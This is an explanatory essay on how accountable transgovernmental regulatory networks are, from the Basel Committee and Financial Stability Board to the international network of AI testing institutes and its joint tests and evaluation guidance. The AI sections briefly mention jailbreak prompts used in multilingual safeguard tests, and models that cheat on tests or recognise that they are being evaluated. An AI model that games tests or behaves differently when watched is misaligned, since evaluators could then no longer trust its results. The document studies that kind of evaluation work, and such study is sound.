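# Global administrative law and the accountability of transnational regulatory networks for AI

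## Networks of regulators and the question of accountability

Transgovernmental networks are standing groups in which officials from national agencies cooperate directly with their foreign counterparts, usually without a treaty or binding votes. Central bankers and securities regulators have long worked this way. In November 2024, governments set up a similar network for bodies that test advanced AI. It was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Global administrative law is the scholarship and practice aimed at making such networks, and other global regulators, accountable for their decisions.

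Banking is the best-studied case. Officials from central banks and supervisory agencies meet in Basel, Switzerland, and agree on a non-binding text. They then write its terms into national regulation at home, as do governments that had no seat at the meeting. Barr and Miller (2006), in *Global Administrative Law*, count over 100 countries that adopted the 1988 Basel agreement on bank capital as their own rules, although its drafters had meant it only for internationally active banks in the Group of Ten industrial countries and Luxembourg. No treaty gave the drafters the power to regulate banks in the other countries, whose parliaments had not sent them. This raises the questions of how a text without legal force comes to shape law and who is accountable for its effects.

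### How a network differs from a treaty organisation

Governments create a treaty organisation by negotiating a founding text, which they ratify under their own constitutions and which sets out what the organisation may do and how it takes decisions. A network has little of this. *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart, 2005) characterises networks by the absence of a binding formal structure for decisions and by informal cooperation among regulators in its place. The members are usually agencies, not states, and the officials who settle a requirement with their foreign counterparts also implement and enforce it against the firms in their own jurisdiction. A diplomat who signs a treaty normally has to leave ratification and enforcement to others.

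Networks mostly produce soft law: written norms that have no legal force but are meant to guide conduct. These norms vary in how firmly they commit members. Under the Basel Committee's *Charter*, members commit to putting its "standards" fully into domestic law by an agreed date. "Guidelines" elaborate on the standards, and "sound practices" describe what supervisors and banks already do, so that others can compare their own practices.

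Kingsbury and colleagues place networks among five types of global administration:

- Formal international organisations act under a treaty or an executive agreement. The UN High Commissioner for Refugees, for instance, determines who has refugee status.
- Networks of national regulators act collectively, with the Basel Committee as the leading example.
- National agencies take decisions at home under an international regime, as an environmental regulator does when it carries out commitments on biodiversity. The name for this is distributed administration.
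- Hybrid bodies combine governments and private parties. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets food-safety standards, gives non-governmental groups a significant part in its process.
- Private bodies perform regulatory functions. The International Organization for Standardization had adopted more than 13,000 product and process standards by 2005.

These are ideal types that overlap in practice. A bank capital standard involves two of them, because a network agrees on the standard and a national agency then turns it into a rule. Much of the disagreement about accountability comes from looking at only one of these steps.

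### The Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten founded the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision at the end of 1974, after the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt in West Germany. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) hosts the Committee and provides its secretariat, and the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee* dates its first meeting to February 1975. The Committee's mandate is to strengthen the regulation, supervision and practices of banks worldwide in the interest of financial stability. By March 2025 it had 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, according to *Bank Capital Reforms* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. The Committee claims no supranational authority, and its decisions are made by consensus and have no legal force. Working groups draft proposals, senior officials revise them, and those without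 broad agreement go back for more work. If members still cannot agree, the Committee may let each jurisdiction choose among agreed alternatives or drop the matter, as it did with the treatment of government debt in its last major round of reform.

Its best-known standards concern bank capital, which is funding from shareholders and retained profits rather than from depositors or lenders. Capital absorbs losses before those creditors lose anything. A capital requirement sets a minimum ratio of capital to the bank's assets, usually weighted by risk. Under the 8% minimum of 1988, a bank with $100 billion in risk-weighted assets needed at least $8 billion in capital. GAO notes that thinly capitalised banks can threaten financial stability in a crisis, while higher requirements can raise banks' funding costs, which households and businesses may end up paying.

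The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the bodies that set such standards. Finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7 created its predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, in February 1999. The leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, turned it into the FSB with a broader mandate in April 2009, during the financial crisis. Under the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012), the FSB coordinates national financial authorities and international standard-setters, assesses vulnerabilities in the financial system and monitors whether members keep their commitments. Its members include finance ministries, central banks, regulators, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the Basel Committee. It too decides by consensus. It has had legal personality as an association under Swiss law since January 2013 (FSB, 2020), but its charter is not intended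 to create legal rights or obligations. Brookings' *The Governance of the Financial Stability Board* (2016) concludes that implementation falls largely to the members while the FSB remains a network.

The charter also has an article on accountability, which commits the FSB to publishing reports and reporting its progress to the G20's ministers and leaders. In August 2026, for example, its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026) that markets remained vulnerable to a disorderly correction, and cautioned ministers about the risks of frontier AI. Such a letter informs ministers, but it is less clear whether it holds anyone to account.

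### What accountability requires

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) defines accountability as a relation in which one party has the right to hold another to a set of standards, to judge whether it has met them, and to impose sanctions if it has not. Anyone who calls a body accountable should therefore be able to say who answers, to whom, by what standard and with what sanction. The first two are clear for the FSB, whose chair reports to the G20 on its behalf. Its mandate supplies a loose standard. The sanction is weak because the charter provides no penalty for poor work, though G20 leaders could presumably narrow the mandate they endorsed.

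"To whom" is the most contested of the four. Under what Grant and Keohane call the delegation model, officials answer to those who entrusted them with power, while under the participation model they answer to the people their decisions affect. National elections satisfy both models because voters confer power and also live under it. Beyond the state, the two groups differ, and a World Bank that answered to the US Treasury Secretary would not always act as one that answered to poor people would. For a Basel standard, the delegation model would make officials accountable to the governments and legislatures that gave central banks and supervisors their powers, and the participation model would make them accountable to banks, depositors and borrowers, including those in countries that adopted the standard but had no seat on the Basel Committee. The participation model also makes it hard to limit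 who is entitled to take part. If being affected were enough, everyone who buys petrol could claim a place in the deliberations of the oil exporters' organisation, OPEC.

Officials with delegated power may be agents, who should do as their principal wishes, or trustees, who should use their own judgement within the purposes of their office. Central bankers are mostly trustees by design, because independence tends to make monetary policy more stable, but it also weakens political control. Barr and Miller point out that Congress cannot discipline the Federal Reserve through its budget, because the Fed is funded by interest on the securities it holds. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another US member of the Committee, is funded by fees from the banks it examines. Officials who are already somewhat insulated from elected politicians at home then meet foreign officials in the same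 position.

Grant and Keohane identify seven forms of accountability that operate in world politics.

| Form | Who holds the power to account | What the power-holder stands to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors in the same organisation | Career prospects |
| Supervisory | States that oversee an organisation | Freedom to act; its head may lose office |
| Fiscal | Funders | Part of its budget |
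| Legal | Courts | Authority or, in serious cases, liberty |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Access to capital, or cheap capital |
| Peer | Counterpart organisations | Their cooperation and support |
| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | Prestige |

Judging transgovernmental networks against this list, Grant and Keohane rated the constraints on them "quite weak". They rated those on multilateral organisations such as the World Bank "strong", the reverse of what many critics of globalisation assumed. Member states supervise and fund the World Bank. With an informal network, it is often unclear who delegated power to it, the general public takes no part, and transparency is typically poor. The remaining checks are peer pressure and bargaining. Peers can demand information from one another and punish bad behaviour, but bargaining curbs abuses only while the members' interests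 differ. When their interests coincide, cooperation can become collusion against outsiders.

That rating dates from 2005 and only partly fits today's Basel Committee. The Committee now has a public charter under which a Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision endorses major decisions and appoints the chair. The Group consists of the central bank governors and heads of supervision of the same 28 jurisdictions, so this apparent supervisory accountability in effect means that Committee officials answer to their own superiors. Peer accountability has grown more. Under a programme that began in 2012, members review how faithfully each of them has implemented the standards, but these reviews do not assess the Committee's choice of standards.

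Grant and Keohane distinguish accountability from other limits on power. They use the term only for judgement after the fact, so impeachment counts as accountability, but a presidential veto, which blocks a decision in advance, counts as a check and balance. They also exclude ordinary bargaining, because a state that fails to get its way in a negotiation has met resistance but has not had to answer for anything.

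Accountability also differs from legitimacy. A body is legitimate if it has the right to exercise its power, or if people accept that it does. Accountability presupposes some legitimacy, because both sides must recognise the standard and the authority of whoever applies it. But people may well accept a committee of experts for its competence even when it explains little, and a body that reports scrupulously to its founders may still seem illegitimate to everyone else. Influence over a body does not create a right to an account from it. A bank whose letter persuades the Basel Committee to soften a draft has influenced the standard, but it has held the Committee to account only if the Committee owed it an answer and someone could impose a consequence for a bad one.

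### Where administrative law runs out

Within a state, administrative law governs how agencies use the powers that legislatures give them. The details vary by country, but Kingsbury, Krisch and colleagues (2005), in *Global Governance as Administration*, find some common elements. An agency must announce what it plans and consult the people it will affect. It must give reasons for its decision, which another body, often a court, can review. These requirements protect individuals from arbitrary power and push officials to attend to broader public interests.

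Bank capital rules go through such a procedure in the United States, but late. The Basel Committee issued the final parts of Basel III, its response to the financial crisis, in 2017 and 2019. US agencies proposed regulations to carry out many of them in September 2023 and had not finalized those regulations by March 2025. Anyone who wanted to challenge the substance of the standards under US administrative law therefore had to wait at least four years after the Committee had settled it. The delay can also be read as evidence that the domestic procedure is more than a formality. The Committee had also invited public comments on its drafts, though under its own procedures rather than a statute.

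The accountability gap arises because the decision moves to a setting where neither domestic nor international procedures clearly apply. Domestic administrative law applies to the rule an agency makes at home after negotiating abroad. It does not govern the foreign officials in those negotiations, and it only occasionally governs what the home officials do there. International law applies mainly to treaties and the organisations they create, and the Basel case involves no treaty. Kingsbury and colleagues observe that even treaties that do lay down administrative procedures usually bind states rather than networks of officials.

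Kingsbury and colleagues reject two arguments that existing arrangements make global bodies accountable enough. International lawyers argue that global bodies answer to states, which answer to their own voters and courts. Administrative lawyers argue that the ordinary procedures for domestic rules provide whatever accountability is needed. Kingsbury and colleagues respond that global norms constrain domestic administrators so much that the formal need to implement a standard at home no longer gives them meaningful independence, and that some global bodies have too much discretion to count as mere agents of states. They admit that this is a matter of judgement on which views differ. It is also partly a matter of fact, since the argument is weaker where national regulators freely depart from what their network agreed.

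Some accountability does exist. Kingsbury and colleagues found that Congress required US agencies to report before agreeing to recommendations of groups such as the Basel Committee, and that some US officials invited public comment before negotiating abroad. They judged such efforts "episodic and fragmented", focused on whatever had become controversial.

The GAO audit is a more recent example of how much a legislature can learn about a regulatory network. Two chairmen in the House of Representatives had asked how US officials handled the Basel III negotiations, and the auditors read nearly 600 internal documents from the US agencies. They could not get the Basel Committee's non-public papers, because its members treat their discussions as confidential. Their assessment of the US agencies was broadly favourable, but the public version of the report omits many statements about negotiating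 positions because the agencies classed them as controlled information. Congress received its version in December 2024, almost six years after the last of the standards, and the public version followed in March 2025.

Scholars and officials take three positions on the accountability gap. Some want global administrative procedures that would require the networks themselves to allow participation, give reasons, accept review and work openly. Others think existing checks are enough, and a more sceptical group holds that procedure legitimises power without restraining it. They disagree over whether non-binding guidance binds in practice, whether courts, legislatures or international law can constrain an informal network, and who gains influence when more people can take part in consultations. AI also raises the question of whether the evaluators of AI models could give reasons, publish records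 and accept review.

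## The international network of AI institutes

An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models or develops methods for testing them. The United Kingdom and the United States launched the first two in November 2023, around the time of an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Japan, Singapore and the European Union followed in early 2024. The institutes soon began working together directly, much as bank supervisors do. Most of them cannot impose rules on companies, and their network has so far agreed only on ways of measuring AI models, not on what developers may build or sell.

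### From Seoul to San Francisco

The network began with a political statement that leaders of ten countries and the European Union endorsed at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) contains a "shared ambition" to develop a network "among key partners", but no binding commitments. The signatories listed steps they might take, such as sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring incidents and building tests together.

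The network's membership changed before the institutes first met. Germany and Italy, which had signed in Seoul, were left out except through the EU, and Kenya, which had not signed, was included. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the US secretaries of commerce and state confirmed in September 2024 that Kenya would be the last of the initial members. The governments do not appear to have published criteria for the choice. CSIS welcomed the network partly as a way to extend US leadership in AI governance. It noted that the EU AI Office, another member, would soon write codes of practice for developers of the most advanced models, almost all of them American, and might draw on the network's work.

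The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the founding meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, and the US institute took the chair. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, houses the institute. NIST's *FACT SHEET* on the launch lists AI developers, academics, civil society leaders and scientists from governments outside the network as guests.

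The mission statement that the members agreed on for the occasion describes them as technical organisations and names four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on matters such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). It qualifies each of the four plans with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". National leaders had endorsed the Seoul text, but the mission statement came from the institutes and offices themselves, which makes the body a transgovernmental network in the sense used for the Basel Committee.

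Funders announced more than $11 million in San Francisco for research on the risks of AI-generated content, by NIST's count. The total combines separate national programmes and gifts and is not a budget for the network. It included $3.8 million from the United States through its aid agency, $1.8 million a year from Korea, $3 million from the Knight Foundation and $1 million from the AI Safety Fund, a collaboration between leading AI developers and philanthropies. Members also agreed that risk assessments of AI models should be transparent, reproducible and "multistakeholder", among other qualities, but did not say whether the network's own decisions should meet the same standard.

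### Three joint tests

Joint testing is the most concrete work the members have done together. In October and November 2024, teams from the US, UK and Singapore ran a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had released for download. They used three public benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and questions in fourteen languages. *A Pilot Testing Exercise* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) reports the scores and explains how they came to differ. Singapore at first measured the model's accuracy in mathematics at 89.9% and the US at 96.4%, although both teams had put the same worked examples in their prompts. After sharing code and logs, the teams traced the discrepancies to how they extracted answers from the model's output and how long an answer they allowed. Singapore's corrected figure was 96.2%.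 On reading comprehension, where the teams had deliberately written different prompts, scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7.

The members acknowledged that these were easy tests that many models had already mastered, but the pilot mattered for its method. If three government teams can disagree by more than six points on school mathematics, a published score means little without a record of how the evaluator obtained it.

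Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which examined whether the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, held in ten languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes summarised the exercise in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (February 2025). The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (using trick prompts to get around a model's safeguards). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages and used a third model to evaluate the responses, and reviewers at the participating institutes checked these evaluations. In a separate strand, the UK tested Mistral Large on two sets of cybersecurity tasks, one of which France had developed internally.

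*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the full report on the language tests, lists 46 contributors and describes who did what. Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, though within about 10 to 15 percentage points. The report identifies both models but not which one produced which results. Its findings rest on a single run per language and, for most languages, only a few reviewers.

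The third exercise, in July 2025, was the largest and tested AI agents, which plan a course of action and use software tools to carry it out. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, and the UK led one on cybersecurity. The United States did not take part. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that agents passed the safety tests in English about 40% of the time. The highest pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. A few combinations of model and type of risk reached 60 to 70%, compared with about 99% in the earlier tests of conversation, although the two exercises used different models and tasks. The automated judges disagreed with human reviewers in roughly a quarter of cases.

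According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the network published these results to accompany a meeting in Vancouver. This time it withheld the names of the models. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), treats test results as secondary to questions of method, which may explain the anonymity. Still, the public learned less about the models with each exercise. The pilot had linked scores to a named model, and the second exercise had at least named the models it tested.

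In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the published reports to work out what each institute did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya contributed ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation to the third exercise, but the records show that Singapore ran them and scored the answers with its own instruments. Kenya and Canada have no documented role in running models in any exercise, so national income alone does not explain the division of work. The records may understate what participants did, and they cannot show whether Canada or Kenya preferred a smaller role. Adan and colleagues found no fourth exercise by October 2026.

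### The members and their place at home

The network had the same ten members in July 2026 as at its founding. The last column of the table gives the number of joint exercises in which Adan and colleagues found a record of each institute running models. The pilot report names only the three institutes that led the pilot.

| Member | Institute | Position at home | Exercises in which it ran models |
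|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Part of the industry and science ministry | 2 |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Based in the innovation ministry, with a research programme run through other bodies | 0 |
| European Union | AI Office | Part of the European Commission, with legal powers under the AI Act | 1 |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | A programme that joins existing state research and security bodies | 1 |
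| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Part of a public agency for information technology | 1 |
| Kenya | Kenya AI Safety Institute | A permanent evaluation team with a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing resources of its own | 0 |
| Korea | Korean AI Safety Institute | Part of a state-funded research institute | 1 |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Based at a university research centre, and works with the digital regulator | 3 |
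| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Part of the science and technology ministry | 3 |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Part of NIST, within the Department of Commerce | 1 |

The EU AI Office is the outlier because it has a role in enforcement. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines, and the Office does this work on its behalf. The American institute's task is to develop guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards. Officials from both can agree on what good testing involves, but only the EU AI Office could use that agreement when enforcing the law.

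The network also gets outside expertise through its members, and this help depends on each government's own contacts. For the third exercise, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* credits researchers from the national science agency, a university institute and three specialist organisations.

China is the most conspicuous absentee, although it attended the Bletchley summit, as Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* observed when the founding members were announced. Most of the developing world is missing too. Kenya is the only African member and the only one that is not a high-income economy, and the network has no members from Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia. This affects the tests. The third exercise included Hindi and Telugu without an Indian institute.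 Adan and colleagues report that the automated judges were least reliable in those languages and Kiswahili. They do not claim that the distribution of roles caused the errors, but the people best placed to notice them had little or no control over the scoring.

### How the network is organised

In early December 2025, CAISI hosted the network's members in San Diego, alongside a large machine-learning conference. The members gave the group its present name, and the UK became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The new name drops the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names.

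Little else about the organisation is public. Neither the Seoul statement nor the mission statement sets out voting rules, a budget, a procedure for admitting members or a secretariat. NIST announced in November 2024 that members meeting in San Francisco would discuss governance, structure and how often to meet. The members do not appear to have published the outcome, the minutes of any meeting or a new mission statement to go with the new name. It is also unclear what happened to the American chair, how the members chose the UK as coordinator, or who will succeed it. The institutes may well have internal terms of reference that outsiders cannot consult.

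No public text requires the AI network's coordinator to report to anyone. The network's members publish its documents on their own websites, and their accounts of the same event sometimes differ. By comparison, the Basel Committee has a public charter and a secretariat, and the Financial Stability Board reports to the G20.

### The consensus of February 2026

The two accounts of the San Diego meeting are a good example. The British one, the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, came out in February 2026 and lists eight areas of agreement. Evaluators should:

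- set clear objectives before they start;
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test;
- adjust the test to its purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its ordinary one;
- check the quality of the work, for example by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings comprehensible to non-specialists;
- take steps to make results valid, including estimates of uncertainty;
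- consider different languages and cultures.

A developer would probably object to little in this consensus. The harder matters are among five open questions, such as how much evaluators should disclose when openness could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability, and whether a test needs a theory of how what it measures could lead to harm. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the consensus came from network members, while the open questions came from discussions between members and the AI industry. Researchers also attended the San Diego meeting, but neither government's account mentions civil society groups there.

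NIST published the American account, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, on 13 February 2026. The agency says that CAISI takes part in the network to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will continue to advocate for US interests there. It adds that the preliminary consensus reflects many of CAISI's efforts, including a draft guide to automated testing that was then open for public comment.

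Officials in any regulatory network represent national interests to some degree, and NIST arguably deserves credit for saying so openly. But the British account presents the same list as shared scientific understanding and does not mention whose interests the members represented. Someone who read only that account would not learn that one participant saw the agreement partly as an extension of its own programme.

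### The best practice document of July 2026

The UK then led work to turn the consensus into fuller guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first such document in July 2026, when members met in Seoul alongside another machine-learning conference. The 20-page *Best Practice* covers the automated evaluation of large language models, which are AI systems that produce text. In an automated evaluation, software scores the answers without a person judging each one, and that software is often a language model too.

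The guidance is intended for third-party evaluators, organisations that test a model but neither developed it nor use it. The network expects governments and businesses to need such evaluators when deciding whether to adopt AI. It expects newcomers to start with existing automated tests. The guidance follows the order in which an evaluator would work.

An evaluator should first decide why it is testing and define exactly what it wants to measure. It should then survey the available benchmarks and check that they measure it. A benchmark on which all the leading models score highly can no longer distinguish between them, and its questions may have been in a model's training data.

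Much of the detail concerns "capability elicitation", which means adjusting prompts and settings until a model shows the level of ability the evaluator wants to measure. Evaluators that tune prompts on the same questions they use for the final score tend to overstate the model's ability. The network therefore advises dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for early exploration, 70 to 80% of the items for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score only. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb because the absolute number of questions matters more.

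Evaluators should also:

- check an automated judge against human judgements on a representative sample;
- keep full logs, with the model version, the provider and every relevant setting;
- look for cheating, such as a model finding the answers online;
- report any sign that a model has recognised that it is being tested;
- give uncertainty estimates with the results.

The advice on settings and judges is consistent with the results of the joint tests. The document does not cite those tests, although it is presented as the product of members' work. It also has no recommendation on testing in different languages, which was the subject of the second exercise and one of the eight areas of consensus five months earlier.

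It relies much more heavily on NIST AI 800-2, the American draft guide. The network names the guide as the most notable work it builds on, takes three principles of test design from it (comparability, validity outside the test and control of costs) and refers readers to it about ten times. It cites the guide as an "initial public draft", so international guidance relies in part on a national text that was not yet final. The other official guidance in the bibliography comes from the UK, Singapore and the European Commission, and the two software packages the network mentions as examples, Inspect and Moonshot, are British and Singaporean. Similarly, in the joint tests, a few well-equipped institutes supplied the instruments.

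The exclusions are extensive. The network does not explain how to build a new evaluation or how to interpret results, so an evaluator learns how to obtain a score but not what to conclude from it. It also leaves out:

- agentic evaluations, which test systems that act through tools;
- red-team tests, in which people or software attack a model to find weaknesses in its safeguards;
- propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
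- human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps a person do a task, compared with something like an internet search;
- assessments that need experts in a particular field, and open-world evaluations, an emerging type of test.

The remaining tests mostly measure capability on fixed questions. That is a reasonable place for a new evaluator to begin, and the network says it may cover the other areas later. But the omitted tests bear most directly on whether a model would misbehave or help someone cause harm, and the members would probably find it harder to agree on them.

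The document's drafting is harder to trace than its content. It names no authors or consultees and has no acknowledgements or summary of comments. Most of its web references carry an access date of 27 March 2026, and the latest works it cites date from May, so drafting evidently continued through the spring. No public draft can be found, and there is no sign that the network invited written comments. The public could comment on the American guide, but through a US procedure that did not cover the network's document.

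Some outsiders had a chance to influence the network informally. Industry representatives attended the San Diego meeting, and the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that industry leaders and civil society organisations joined the members in Seoul. By then the document was complete. There is no public list of who attended either meeting or what they asked for. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) mentions only network members' experience as a source for the guidance.

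Three institutes have published their own papers on the questions left open in February. Singapore's is about how to test whole AI systems, Canada's is about what evaluators should disclose, and France's is about what to prioritise when resources are short. These are national contributions rather than agreed positions. The UK AI Security Institute announced in July that members would next work on further guidance, particularly on agents. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of that guidance, a new member or another meeting.

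## The case for administrative procedures at the global level

Reformers want global regulatory bodies to follow procedures much like those that govern a national agency. Their case rests on the claim, made by Kingsbury and colleagues, that much of global governance is administration and should be judged as such. Domestic lawyers tend to define administration as state action that is neither legislative nor judicial. The global equivalent is action that neither makes a treaty nor simply settles a dispute between parties. This includes a wide range of work, such as setting standards, deciding who counts as a refugee and overseeing how national agencies carry out what their officials agreed abroad.

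The 2005 definition of global administrative law covers the mechanisms, principles and practices, and the shared understandings behind them, that affect how accountable global administrative bodies are, with particular emphasis on transparency, participation, reasoned decisions, legality and effective review. The definition is broader than law in the strict sense, since it would include a committee's habit of posting its drafts online.

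Treating global governance as administration makes complaints about it more specific. Critics had often accused international bodies of a democratic deficit, but the obvious remedy, a world parliament, was not feasible. Administrative law works alongside elections within states, but some of its procedures could work without them. A critic can ask whether a committee published its draft or answered the main objections, and the committee can correct either failure.

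Reformers could also pursue these procedures through national law, by requiring each country's officials to consult the public before they negotiate abroad. Kingsbury and colleagues think this would be fairly easy for networks, because the same national officials agree on the standards and implement them. But countries would impose different requirements on the same negotiation, and powerful countries would have more influence than weak ones. The people a standard affects may also differ from the publics the negotiators answer to. These are the main reasons for having global procedures as well.

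### What each procedure does

Legality is the background standard. It requires a body to stay within its mandate and to follow its own rules until it changes them by a regular process. Compliance is easiest to test when a founding text defines the body's powers. Stewart (2014), in *Addressing Problems of Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance*, notes that networks often have no charter. The Basel Committee has one, but the AI network has not published one, so an outsider would struggle to show that it had exceeded its powers. Some reformers would add substantive standards, such as proportionality, under which a measure may not do more harm than its aim justifies.

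Publicity has to start before a decision, because otherwise outsiders learn about it only when they can no longer influence it. A body first announces who its members are and what they plan to decide, then publishes the drafts and the evidence, and after the decision publishes the record and the result. Networks are especially prone to disclosing decisions too late. *U.S. Administrative Law* (Stewart 2005) explains that networks work informally and keep the confidentiality of diplomacy, while treaty organisations act largely through formal public acts and often let businesses and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) observe. Some networks have become more open. For example, by 2005 IOSCO, the network of securities regulators, had a website with abundant material on its internal decisions.

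Publicity has drawbacks. Negotiators may find it harder to compromise in public, and trade officials worry that early disclosure would mobilise industries that want protection from imports. Publishing everything may also not help much, because few people can understand a mass of raw documents without explanation.

Participation takes different forms for individual decisions and general rules. Before a body penalises a particular person or country, it should tell them the case against them, let them respond, and consider their response. For a general rule, the usual method is notice and comment, in which the body publishes a draft, invites written comments from anyone and answers them before the rule is final. The World Organisation for Animal Health, whose standards have a role in trade law, uses this method. Through either procedure, officials can learn about effects outside their specialty.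 Outsiders get no vote, but they do get a record of what they told the officials, which they can later compare with the decision.

That comparison is easier if officials must give reasons. They should identify the rule or objective behind a decision, explain how the evidence supports it and say why they rejected the main objections. They should also explain any departure from an earlier decision. This requirement guards against decisions based on bargaining or convenience, which officials would find awkward to defend in writing. For its second capital accord, Basel II, the Basel Committee posted drafts, invited comments and gave reasons with each revision. Kingsbury and colleagues found in 2005 that global bodies had begun to give reasons in individual cases, such as the suspension of an athlete for doping, but seldom did so when they made rules.

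Officials are poor judges of their own mistakes, so review lets someone with a right to complain bring a decision to a separate body. That body obtains the record, compares it with a standard and publishes a finding. Depending on its powers, it can annul the decision, return it for reconsideration or only criticise it. The Court of Arbitration for Sport, for example, hears appeals from athletes whom sports authorities have suspended for doping.

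Stewart argues that these procedures work much better together. Publicity lets people submit useful comments, which give officials specific points to answer, and the reasons officials give show whether they answered them. Review gives officials a motive to take the earlier steps seriously. He also thinks regulators can benefit, because comments supply information that a specialised committee may lack, and governments and companies are more likely to adopt a standard if they can see how the committee reached it.

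Kingsbury and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy with national agencies has limits. Domestic administrative law developed around binding orders from an identifiable agency. Most global bodies only make recommendations, often after informal discussions among several institutions. It may therefore be unclear when consultation should begin, which document a reviewer should examine and who is responsible for it.

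### Three cases: a bank, a sanctions list and a trade ban

The World Bank's Board created the Inspection Panel in 1993, when critics were attacking the Bank for financing dams that displaced local communities. People who believe a project harms them because the Bank has broken its own policies can ask the Panel to investigate. The Bank's management responds, the Panel advises on whether to investigate, and the Board decides. If the Board approves an investigation, the Panel carries it out and reports its findings to the Board.

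Kingsbury and colleagues wrote in 2005 that the Panel could not halt or change a project and could test projects only against the Bank's own policies, not international law in general. Several regional development banks nevertheless copied the model, some with more power to broker settlements. The Panel seems to have had influence beyond its formal powers. Stewart cites research by Hale, who found that releasing information alone affected the Bank's behaviour in over half the cases. This is good evidence that review and publicity reinforce each other, though it does not show how often complainants ended up better off.

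The second case concerns individuals. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a committee of the UN Security Council listed people and firms suspected of financing terrorism, which obliged governments to freeze their assets. Those listed had no hearing and did not know the committee was considering them. One of the firms was Al-Barakaat, a money-transfer network, and freezing its assets cut off tens of thousands of Somalis from money that relatives sent home. Three Swedish citizens of Somali descent challenged their listing in a European court. The court refused interim relief, but the committee soon removed two of them from the list. It also set up a procedure for requesting removal, though a listed person still had to find a government to make the request.

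In *Kadi* (2008), the European Court of Justice annulled the EU measures that froze the assets of a Saudi businessman and Al-Barakaat, because neither had received a hearing or effective review. In Resolution 1904 the following year, the Security Council created an ombudsperson to whom listed people could apply directly for removal. The ombudsperson collects information from governments, puts the case to the applicant and reports to the committee. Since Resolution 1989 (2011), a recommendation to remove someone takes effect after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep the listing or a member refers the matter to the Security Council.

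This comes close to independent review, but the Council makes the final decision, and the office covers only the list for Al-Qaida and, later, Islamic State. Litigation was probably a major reason for the change. Stewart credits *Kadi* and similar cases with another reform, publishing summaries of why each person is on the list.

In *Shrimp-Turtle* (1998), the World Trade Organization (WTO) applied similar principles to a national government. The United States had banned shrimp imports from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. The WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a country could restrict trade for an environmental purpose but objected to how American officials decided on certification. Exporting countries had no formal opportunity to be heard or to answer arguments against them. Those denied certification received no written reasons and could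 not seek review. The United States therefore had to provide a fairer procedure for foreigners who were affected by its decisions but had no vote there.

None of these bodies is an informal network. The World Bank has a Board that can order its staff to cooperate, the Security Council faced courts that could block its measures in Europe, and the WTO rests on a treaty with a system for settling disputes. Stewart lists about seven specialised reviewing bodies or groups of them, and none examines the decisions of a network. Consultation is the procedure that networks have developed most. The Basel Committee and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, have both invited outside comments on their rules. The Task Force has also let jurisdictions respond before it lists them as uncooperative.

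### Three justifications, and the procedures they require

Supporters of global administrative law give different reasons for it. Kingsbury and colleagues distinguish three aims: keeping officials within their mandate, protecting rights and supporting democracy. A body that achieves one of these aims may fail to achieve the others.

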